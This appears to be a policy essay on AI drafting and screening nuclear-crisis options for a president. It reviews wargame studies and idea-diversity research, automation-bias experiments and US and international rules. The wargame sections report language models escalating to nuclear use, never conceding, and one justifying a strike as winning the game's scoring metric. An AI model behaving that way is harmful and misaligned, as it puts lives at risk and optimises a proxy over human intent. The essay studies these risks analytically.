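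Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in December 2025. At his nomination hearing that October, a senator said that the commander must give the president "a broad array of options" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). The senator was worried about a gap in the American response to an enemy's limited nuclear strike. In March 2026, Correll told a House subcommittee that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war (The Washington Times, 2026). At his command's annual symposium in Omaha, he said that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernized nuclear command and control (Salem, *STRATCOM*). Both remarks are consistent with using AI to write options or only to sort sensor data.

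Ty Neuman, an Air Force general, suggested in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that AI could choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces that would fire. The AI would do this after the president had chosen an option.

The lack of public evidence is not very reassuring. Strategic Command would be unlikely to announce a drafting tool, since even GAO's auditors did not see the war plan. The November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, which Shanahan cites as evidence of a growing consensus, reserves for humans the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not specify who or what writes the options.

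AI could also reach a president's list indirectly, through the Indo-Pacific and European commands, which plan the conventional operations that would accompany or replace a nuclear strike in their regions. These two commands were due to receive Thunderforge first. If the prototype becomes a working tool, a president might compare a nuclear strike that officers wrote themselves with a conventional attack that software helped draft, and the briefing page might present both in the same way.

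## Which options language models choose in simulated nuclear crises

Outsiders can't tell whether any nuclear staff already uses a language model, but researchers can put a model in a simulated crisis, give it a list of options and record what it picks. The best-known such experiment, which appeared in February 2026, drew attention because AI models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for backing down.

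### Thirty options and 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London (not the Payne who wrote about Schlesinger), ran the experiment reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve stopped after 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory won.

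Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder", a sequence of steps towards all-out war that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only the words.

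With some exceptions for threats, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' hidden numbers, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher.

| Kind of option | Entries on the list | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|---|
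| Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender | 8 | Never |
| Return of all forces to their pre-crisis positions | 1 | 45 times (6.9%) |
| Protests, sanctions and conventional force | 11 | About half of all choices |
| Nuclear alerts, tests and threats against enemy forces | 4 | About 40% |
| Nuclear strikes and threats of strategic attack | 6 | Between 4% and 11% |

Payne gives exact counts only for the concessions and the return to pre-crisis positions. The other shares are estimates based on his totals of nuclear actions, which leave out each game's last turn.

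Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and calls tactical use (a strike on a military target) "less common". He later gives the same figure as the share of games with tactical use. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to threats. Both of Payne's figures could be right, since each would mean 20 games out of 21. The exception for tactical use would be a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

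The count of games with nuclear use is probably a little high. Payne included every action at or above the level of a limited strike, including two threats in which nobody fires a weapon. He notes three occasions on which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. If those were three different games and no strike followed, the share would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. The count also includes nuclear use that resulted from accidents. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately, and it did so once.

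### Why no model made a concession

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of his game offer a simpler explanation. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, which decided who won. The leaders also had no way to settle. A game ended when one side won enough ground or surrendered, when both chose all-out nuclear war, or when time ran out. The list of options included proposing a ceasefire, but the game would have continued even if both sides had chosen it in the same turn.

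The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the leader read that appearing weak would set off a "cascade of defections" among allies. In another, hesitation meant annihilation and success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched first was doing roughly what the text recommended.

The list also lacked the kind of concession that helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Apart from the ceasefire proposal, every conciliatory entry was one-sided. A leader could pull back or surrender, but could not offer to remove missiles if the other side removed its own. A model could have put such an offer in its public statement, but Kennedy's advisers feared a public trade and agreed to a secret one.

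The scoring does not fully explain the models' choices. The smallest concession, a symbolic gesture of restraint, had a value of −5, and returning to pre-crisis positions had a value of 0, a small difference on a scale that ran to 1,000. Yet the models returned to their pre-crisis positions 45 times and never made the gesture. That fits Payne's suggestion that they avoided anything described as a concession, regardless of its value.

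### Earlier and later games

In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign policy decision-makers for rival nations. The five models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, or launch cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, and another model made up the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but they took peaceful actions more often than violent ones, and extreme violence was rare. Unlike a trade agreement, no option on Payne's list could benefit both countries.

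Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine*, which put models through a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and told them to behave as a team of human players would. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and easily swayed by changes in the scenario. The crisis began with arms deliveries and ships shadowing an American carrier, so the comparison provides little evidence about nuclear choices. Payne's own game had no human players. Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality launch exercise did have them, but it involved a single decision under an incoming attack, which is too different from Payne's long duels to serve as a baseline.

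Two studies later in 2026 found less nuclear use. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

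League and Dawson caution that they ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the lack of set goals or the lack of a menu, the two ways their game differed from Payne's, kept the peace. Their last version does suggest that removing the menu is not enough, since the models were still writing their own moves when the nuclear strikes began. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, had proposed another cause, the texts from which models learn. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyze threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a war or tolerating defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to win may bring out habits learned from these texts.

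The other study tested more models with single questions. Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge contract, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that, on questions about how far to escalate, the models chose a nuclear option between about 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

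Those figures are far lower than 95 per cent, but much of the gap arises because the researchers counted different things. Scale AI counted individual answers, while Payne counted games that included at least one strike or grave threat among roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, 96 per cent of such games would include at least one. This calculation is rough because moves in a real game depend on each other and the two studies define a nuclear option differently. But Payne's models chose strikes or threats of strategic attack in only 4 to 11 per cent of their turns, which is not obviously more than Scale AI found.

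Deadlines probably explain some of the remaining differences. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. At the end of a contest for mineral deposits, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and chose a limited nuclear strike. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

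### Choosing an option and writing one

Researchers learn which option a model puts first when it chooses from a list, and which options it produces when it generates one. A model that never picks a private trade in a game might still include one if an officer asked it for ten ideas. Another might pick a blockade whenever one was listed but never include one in a list it wrote itself.

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, but he did not ask them for a list of options. His results are therefore evidence of which options models prefer, but don't show what options they would come up with themselves. League and Dawson came closer, because their models had to compose each move, but one move a turn reveals little about the range of options a model could propose. None of these games show whether a model would offer a president a wider choice than a human staff would.

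The researchers' lists also limit what the models can choose. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares models' advice in different languages. The model advises a country competing for a scarce resource, using a scale of 11 levels that runs from "pass" and a formal protest up to nuclear launch and includes no offers or concessions. The prompt says that the leadership expects the model to "WIN", that only the model's side has nuclear weapons, and that launching them wins immediately. A model that recommended a launch under those rules might only be following instructions. Scale AI advises writers of such multiple-choice tests to check whether the options leave out answers that models would have given.

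### If a similar model screened the list

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody was giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but models were already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". A model in that role could influence a president without making the final choice. Planning tools already make some choices when they screen and rank drafts before anyone reads them.

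None of these studies had a model shorten a list of options for a leader, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a staff used a model with the preferences that Payne observed to reduce 30 options to five. All eight concessions, including the ceasefire proposal, might disappear, and the president would not know that they had been there. The model might also remove nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, so it might leave strikes off a shortlist, then restore them if an officer added that the enemy's ultimatum expired at noon.

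Payne recorded only each model's first choice, so a ceasefire could have ranked second every time and remained on a list cut to five options. A model playing a leader who is trying to hold territory may also rank options differently from one advising a leader.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving a model one of Payne's crises and his 30 options in random order. In separate trials, they would ask it to choose an option as the leader, rank the whole list for a president, cut the list to five, and write its own list without seeing his. They would repeat each request many times, giving the aim as winning in some runs and ending the fighting in others, and ask military officers to do the same tasks. If the model kept concessions on its shortlists about as often as the officers did, there would be much less reason to worry. If it included concessions in its own lists but cut them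 from shortlists, staffs could safely use it to draft options but not to screen them.

### Objections to the simulations

Models often answer the same question differently when asked again. Scale AI asked each escalation question five times, and on average a model gave five identical answers to only 43 per cent of the questions. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for the least consistent model to 72 per cent for the most consistent. Two officers who sent a model the same request could therefore receive different recommendations. Adding phrases that increased pressure towards a nuclear strike changed the rate of nuclear choices by no more than about 8 percentage points, and for five of the eight models the shift could have been chance. The country being advised mattered more. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised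 the United States. Scale AI's researchers say their benchmark can't determine whether this difference is a bias or a reasonable judgment about two countries in very different positions.

Another objection is that nobody dies in a simulation. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models yield data on models, not on how people behave in a crisis. Some of the models' reasoning does look like that of a player trying to win a game. GPT-5.2's justification for a nuclear attack near the end of one game included the statement that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)". The objection is a strong reason not to treat the 95 per cent figure as a forecast of war between human leaders. It matters less for a screening tool, because software that ranked options for a real president would also have nothing at stake and would work towards whatever measure of success the staff had given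 it.

The models are also out of date. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three soon, and companies have since released them. His Claude model dated from May 2025, nine months before he published. Scale AI's eight models ranged from 8 to 23 per cent, so results depend heavily on which model a staff uses. Scale AI also found that models which behaved alike on escalation often differed on arms control, so a good result in one area is weak evidence of a good result in the other. Payne describes 21 games as too few for robust statistical confidence in all his findings. A staff that wanted to know how its own tool ranks a ceasefire would have to test that tool, and retest it after every update.

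## Whether AI help widens or narrows the options people consider

Payne's games could not show how wide a range of options a model lists, or how its list affects the people who read it. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from research on innovation. Researchers in business schools and computer science have asked people and language models to come up with toys, fitness products and metaphors, and measured how much the answers differed. A few experimenters have studied whether people accept a machine's advice on military tasks. None of this research covered a head of government, a planning staff or a nuclear crisis. The results suggest what to look for in a staff that uses these tools, but the size of any effect there is unknown.

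### Counting kinds instead of entries

A measure of breadth has to count kinds of action. One that suits option lists comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* It starts from the share of the list that belongs to each kind of option, written pᵢ for kind i, and gives an "effective number" of kinds:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

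The sum inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a whole is spread over its parts. If every kind is equally common, the result is the number of kinds.

Suppose a list of ten options has eight nuclear strikes, one blockade and one private message to the enemy, so the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The strikes contribute 0.179 to the entropy and the other two kinds contribute 0.230 each, for a total of 0.639. Raising e to that power gives about 1.9, so the list is slightly less varied than one split evenly between two kinds of option.

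| List | Entries | Kinds | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62, if all its options count as one kind | 14 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nine strikes and a 72-hour pause | 10 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Eight strikes, a blockade and a private message | 10 | 3 | 1.9 |
| One strike, a blockade and a private message | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| The 200 drafts in the earlier invented example | 200 | 9 | 6.0 |
| The three options the president saw in that example | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

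The measure has faults. Deleting seven of the eight strikes raises the score from 1.9 to 3.0, although the leader has no new options. Adding a pause to a list of nine strikes barely changes the score, yet the pause may be the one option the leader needed. The score is safer to read together with the number of kinds of option and the share of the list that belongs to the largest kind.

Measuring breadth also requires deciding what counts as a different kind of option. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and gave them a breadth score of 6.2, which fell to 1.9 when they left out answers that offered several metaphors. A strike that would kill 100,000 people is probably the same kind of option as one that would kill 2 million, yet respondents in the Iran survey chose differently once they had seen both. So even a list that scores well on breadth can influence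 a leader's choice through comparisons between its options.

### Better ideas that resemble each other

Lee and Chung ran the experiment that drew the most attention to narrowing. They randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, such as thinking of a gift or inventing a toy from a brick and a fan. Each person submitted one idea, and outside judges tended to rate the ideas from ChatGPT users more highly. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton business school, then compared the ideas with one another.

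Of the toys people invented with ChatGPT, 94 per cent shared concepts with other toys, according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from the Mack Institute, the Wharton centre where two of the study's three researchers work. Nine people independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The toys people invented without ChatGPT were all unique, and the ChatGPT groups produced narrower sets of ideas across five experiments, HR Dive reports.

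The 94 per cent figure comes from one task and two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). Even so, something similar could happen in a planning staff. Several officers might privately ask the same model for ideas and arrive at a meeting proposing the same strike. Their colleagues would think the officers had reached the idea independently. Each officer would have had good reason to bring it, since it was probably better than what he or she would have written alone.

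A larger study, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4, all for things that college students might buy for under $50. Potential customers said they were more likely to buy GPT-4's products, and its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth. But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike, with an average similarity score of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas.

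The group then applied the same test to data from three earlier studies by other researchers, on subjects such as recycling businesses and new uses for everyday objects. The machine's sets were less diverse in all 32 comparisons, though the gap ranged from small to very large. The gap tended to be largest on complex, open-ended problems, a category that includes nuclear crises.

Part of this gap may come from the way researchers measure it. They usually convert the text of each idea into numbers, which reflect style as well as content. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of two people who recommended eating more fruit in different words and scored only 0.37 for similarity. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, because the model had described both in the same phrases. Deng and colleagues accept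 that there is a gap between people and models, but estimate that such measures can make it look two or three times as large as it is. Terwiesch and colleagues had tried to allow for style by having a model rewrite all 400 of their ideas, and 80 to 90 per cent of the gap remained.

The ideas that models miss matter less if they are bad. Terwiesch and colleagues found some evidence that they are, because the further a student's idea was from the nearest machine idea, the less customers wanted to buy it. But while researchers can ask customers whether they would buy a shoe with a folding heel, nobody can check beforehand whether an unusual offer would stop a nuclear war, and most of Kennedy's advisers disliked the private trade of October 1962.

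### Whether other models would help

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, doubt that a staff would gain much by combining lists from several companies' models. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open questions of the kind real users ask. Answers from two different models were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar, depending on the pair. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups in a plot of the 25 models' metaphors about time, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

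Schaeffer and colleagues challenge both the plot and the comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with those for answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same question that expressed clearly different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs passed the earlier paper's threshold for sameness. Pairs in the earlier paper passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. Neither group collected answers from people, so neither can say whether a crowd's answers would have been more varied.

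In Schaeffer's collection of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent contained a river, but there were also 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. These rarer answers mean that a user can draw out alternatives, which they could not do if the model produced only two tight clusters of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues report that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

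Terwiesch and colleagues tested a combined list of 25 ideas from each of four companies' models. It scored 0.763 for diversity, against 0.773 for students' ideas, a difference that could be due to chance. The best single model scored 0.756, so combining models added little to choosing a good one. It mainly protects a staff that does not know which model to choose. The models' scores varied widely, and newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, came last at 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organizers.

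### One list or many

Whether a model would narrow a president's list depends partly on whom it replaces. Deng and colleagues distinguished similarity between sessions from similarity among the ideas within one session, which earlier studies had mixed together.

Researchers asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 separate sessions. They excluded participants who spent much of the task on other screens, in case they were consulting a chatbot. GPT-4o then labeled all the ideas by the type of fitness they served, the need they met and the form of the product, which gave 810 possible combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89.

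Within a single session, the model did as well as a person at bringing in new categories. Each new idea could add up to three, and the average was about one for both. Across sessions, the model started in much the same place every time, while people's starting points varied because each person knew different things.

If one officer now writes the first draft alone, a model's ten options might be about as varied as the officer's. If ten people from different offices now contribute, replacing them with one model would probably leave out some kinds of action, even if someone asks the model many times. In groups of ten, with ten ideas each, people covered an average of 59 combinations and the model covered 40.

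Deng and colleagues found that the problem persists in a newer model. They repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, and looked only at the first idea from each session. Ten people's first ideas covered about 14 categories on average, while ten of the model's covered 4.2. The lowest possible number is 3, so almost every session opened with nearly the same product. In this test, the model varied least in its first idea, which is the one a leader or an editor is likely to anchor on.

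The 99 people in the comparison may have considered a wider range of options than a real nuclear staff would. They were strangers recruited online, while nuclear planners share their training, their guidance and often their careers. Earlier research that Deng and colleagues review suggests that experts are especially prone to fixation, in which a familiar solution crowds out others. A large expert staff produced SIOP-62 without any help from a language model. Nobody has measured the breadth of a modern staff's lists in the same way, so a model that is narrower than the 99 strangers could still be broader than the officers it would assist.

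### Instructions that widen the list

The same experiments provide the clearest evidence that AI help can widen the options people consider. Deng and colleagues gave the model the identity of an invented ordinary person in each session, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The model's ideas then covered 208 combinations, the same number as people's ideas. Using the identities of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced only 164, perhaps because the texts models learn from often mention these entrepreneurs together. The identity prompts the model to draw on a different part of what it knows in each session.

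Giving a session an identity also made its ten ideas more alike, because the identity influenced every later idea. Deng and colleagues countered this with a second instruction, which told the model to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then write out the ideas. They gave a group of people a similar procedure.

| Who wrote the ideas (83 people or sessions, ten ideas each) | Ordinary procedure | With a round of revision |
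|---|---|---|
| People | 196 combinations | 184 combinations |
| Model without an identity | 85 | 152 |
| Model with a different identity in each session | Not reported for this group size | 240 |

With both instructions, the model covered 22 per cent more combinations than people did. Deng and colleagues found the same ranking of methods when they repeated the work with two newer models. Revision helped less when the model produced its ideas one at a time, as people had in the ordinary procedure, than when it produced them all at once.

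A staff could copy this in a few minutes by asking a model to suggest options as a naval blockade planner, an ally's foreign minister, a sanctions lawyer and a former ambassador to the enemy's capital. But the measure shows only that ideas fall into different categories, and a model told to be bold and different may write options that no force could carry out. A feasibility check would remove them, and the final list could be as narrow as before.

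Other studies have found that invented identities do not fix the lack of variety in a model's answers. In data that Terwiesch and colleagues took from a study of recycling businesses, giving the model a random identity made its answers more alike in all four comparisons, with similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.56 in one. A preregistered experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026), tested three families of models with identities based on its participants' real backgrounds. It also tried prompts in the participants' native languages and settings that make a model's word choice more random. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, and increasing the randomness further added variety only by producing broken text.

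The studies may conflict partly because they used different tasks. Fitness products fall into obvious types, and giving a model an identity can help it reach them, while the preregistered experiment asked for creative metaphors. Military options fall into types, as products do, but they are also complex, like the recycling problems. A staff therefore could not assume that giving a model an identity would work for military options, and would have to count the kinds of options in its own lists.

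When Terwiesch and colleagues raised the number of machine ideas from 100 to 1,000, the range of ideas grew steadily until it was almost as wide as people's, though some areas that people had explored remained hard to reach. In the earlier invented example, 4 of 200 drafts, or 2 per cent, included the private offer. If each draft were an independent draw, ten drafts would include one only about 18 per cent of the time, and 200 drafts about 98 per cent of the time. Generating more drafts therefore makes rare options more likely to appear, but a leader cannot read 200 options, so this helps only if the screening step keeps the rare ones.

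One of the most successful methods in the study had people identify unmet needs and the model propose solutions. On a nuclear staff, officers and diplomats might first write down what the enemy fears, what the ally needs and what would let each side stop. The model would then propose actions for each of these.

### What people add to a list they have been shown

A narrow draft could do harm because, as decades of experiments suggest, the people who receive it often do not fill the gaps. In the research that Deng and colleagues review, product developers who first saw examples of existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. People also borrowed from examples after the experimenter had told them not to. One reason is that recalling some items from a set makes the others harder to recall. Another is that people reuse what they have just seen without noticing. Asking for more effort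 does not seem to solve the problem. The people who revised their own ten ideas to make them as different as possible ended up with ideas no more varied than those of people who had never revised.

Weiner found that people who wanted to refuse a launch did not ask for that option when their list left it out. The same would apply to a list that officers had written, but a machine's list would usually be longer and arrive sooner, before anyone in the room had formed an idea of their own.

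Eric Gilbert and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect. More than 800 people in over 40 countries read a set of creative ideas, some from ChatGPT and some from earlier participants, and then wrote one of their own. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse collection than people who saw none, although their individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI ideas had no such effect. The result may differ from the others because every participant had to write an idea afterwards. A staff that must add an option to a machine's list is in the same position, unlike one that only has to approve the list.

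The preregistered metaphor experiment gives the best evidence on whether people or the model should write first. Some participants wrote without AI, some worked from ideas a model supplied, and some wrote their own ideas and had a model refine them. The whole collection became less diverse when the model supplied the ideas, but not when it refined people's own. Without AI, people writing in a second language contributed more variety than native speakers, but that advantage was undetectable when the model supplied the ideas. Members of a planning staff differ in a similar way, since a submariner, a lawyer and a Korea specialist would start with different ideas.

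Meincke gives similar advice in Knowledge at Wharton, suggesting that teams start with human ideas before bringing in a model. The evidence for such a firm recommendation is thin and conflicts in part with Gilbert's result, in which the machine's ideas came first and diversity rose. The two experiments set different tasks and may have differed in how many AI ideas each person saw. Neither involved time pressure, which is the main reason a staff would want to skip its own draft. None of these experiments counted what officers add to a list of military options when asked only to review it.

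### When a model rewrites the page

An AI model can change how people see the options on a list even if it adds none. *Shaping Choices* (2025), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment with 274 American undergraduates. Each student read about one fictional operation, either attacking the leader of a violent network in a crowded city or clearing explosives from a village. Half read it in dense military jargon. The others also received a version that an AI tool had put into plain language. The text then gave the operation either a 50 per cent chance of success or a 50 per cent chance of failure, which are equivalent.

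Students who read about success rated the operation as more desirable than students who read about failure, with averages of 6.43 and 5.88. The AI's plain language had a slightly larger effect, with ratings of 6.48 against 5.74 for jargon. But neither the positive wording nor the plain language made a measurable difference when the students had to say yes or no to military action.

A small rise in an operation's attractiveness may change few people's yes-or-no answers. It might matter more when a leader is comparing several options and two of them are close, but the experiment cannot test that because each student saw only one operation. Students in the AI group had also read both versions, so some of the effect may come from reading the case twice. Terwiesch and colleagues found no meaningful change in customers' willingness to buy when a model rewrote students' product ideas, so AI rewriting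 does not always make a proposal more appealing.

The result is most relevant to lists written partly by a model and partly by people. If a model describes a conventional strike in clear sentences and an overworked officer describes a blockade in abbreviations, the strike may look better only because its description is easier to read.

### Accepting a machine's wrong answer

The best test of automation bias on people in uniform comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether the aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The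 advice was sometimes wrong. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

On the five easier pictures, where the correct answer was visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets would follow it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent.

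Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and interpret this as a sign of distrust in algorithms. That figure is probably too high. The public should have had about 1,580 easier trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis uses 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

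Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. That is sensible if the description is true for the task at hand. A nuclear staff would hear a similar description of a planning tool that scored 97 per cent in an Air Force trial, although the trial tested it on other problems. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

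The experiment is reassuring about trained people, but it tested an easier task than reviewing a list of options. Every picture had a correct answer, and each cadet chose an answer before the advice arrived, the order that seems to protect people's own judgment. The cadets were students whose course director gave them a small bonus for taking part, and the comparison group had taken the test three years earlier.

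The larger gap is that Kahn and colleagues could measure only what automation researchers call errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. With an option list, an error of omission would be a president or officer failing to notice that the software had left out a blockade. A bad option is at least on the list, where a colleague may object to it.

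The Pentagon may not be collecting the evidence that would fill this gap. Defense One (March 2026) found little sign that the department was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them. A former senior official who had worked to deploy AI in combat settings blamed the pace of the work and said of such monitoring that "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

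## Rules and proposals on who writes the options

Several governments have promised that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise while choosing from three options that software had drafted, screened and ranked. A few words can determine whether a promise also covers the software, and most current wording covers only the launch.

### What American law covers

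The main US rule is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defense policy act. Under it, the use of AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle applies after the president has decided, and it means software could not fire a missile by itself. The section also protects the way weapons function and the checks that confirm an order is genuine, but not the list of options from which the president chose.

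The same section records a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI could "improve the efficiency of planning processes to reduce the risk of collateral damage". A planner could take this as encouragement to have software draft options, especially strikes that would kill fewer civilians. In the Iran survey, adding a strike of that kind raised support for nuclear use.

The campaign group Encode, which helped to develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and communications and keeps "final authorization" with humans. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, argues that AI raises problems that keeping a human in the loop does not solve. One is automation bias, which can leave decision-makers merely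 watching the software make decisions.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act that would go further than Section 1638, which is only a statement of policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the act would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Both provisions concern the moment of decision. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Her ban would have come closer to covering the option list, because choosing targets is a large part of drafting a strike, but it would not have covered software that left a blockade off the list. Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the committee's text. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

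### Commitments between governments

France, Britain and the United States used broader wording in 2022, when they promised in a UN working paper, quoted by Shanahan, to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. An option list directly informs such a decision, so on an ordinary reading the promise covers drafting, screening and ranking options. But the working paper does not mention AI, and "involvement" is a low standard that an officer might meet by approving a machine's draft.

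The State Department's first draft of a political declaration on military AI included a nearly identical sentence as good practice for all governments, but the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan gives no reason for the change. He describes the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi as a nonbinding understanding that AI must never replace human judgment in "the authorization or execution of nuclear weapon launches". The agreement covers the launch order and the launch itself, but nothing before them.

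President Trump and Xi reached another understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is broader than the Biden–Xi agreement because it includes conventional war, but it is weaker because a person can be involved without being in control. Bessent also spoke of "military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", which seems to imply that software would make some of them. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*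 (2026). Neither account mentions nuclear weapons or the drafting of options.

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration on the same day. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) lists their points of agreement as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and an old vow against nuclear war, but not AI. The three governments discussed human control over nuclear decisions at the same summit, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which credits the *South China Morning Post*.

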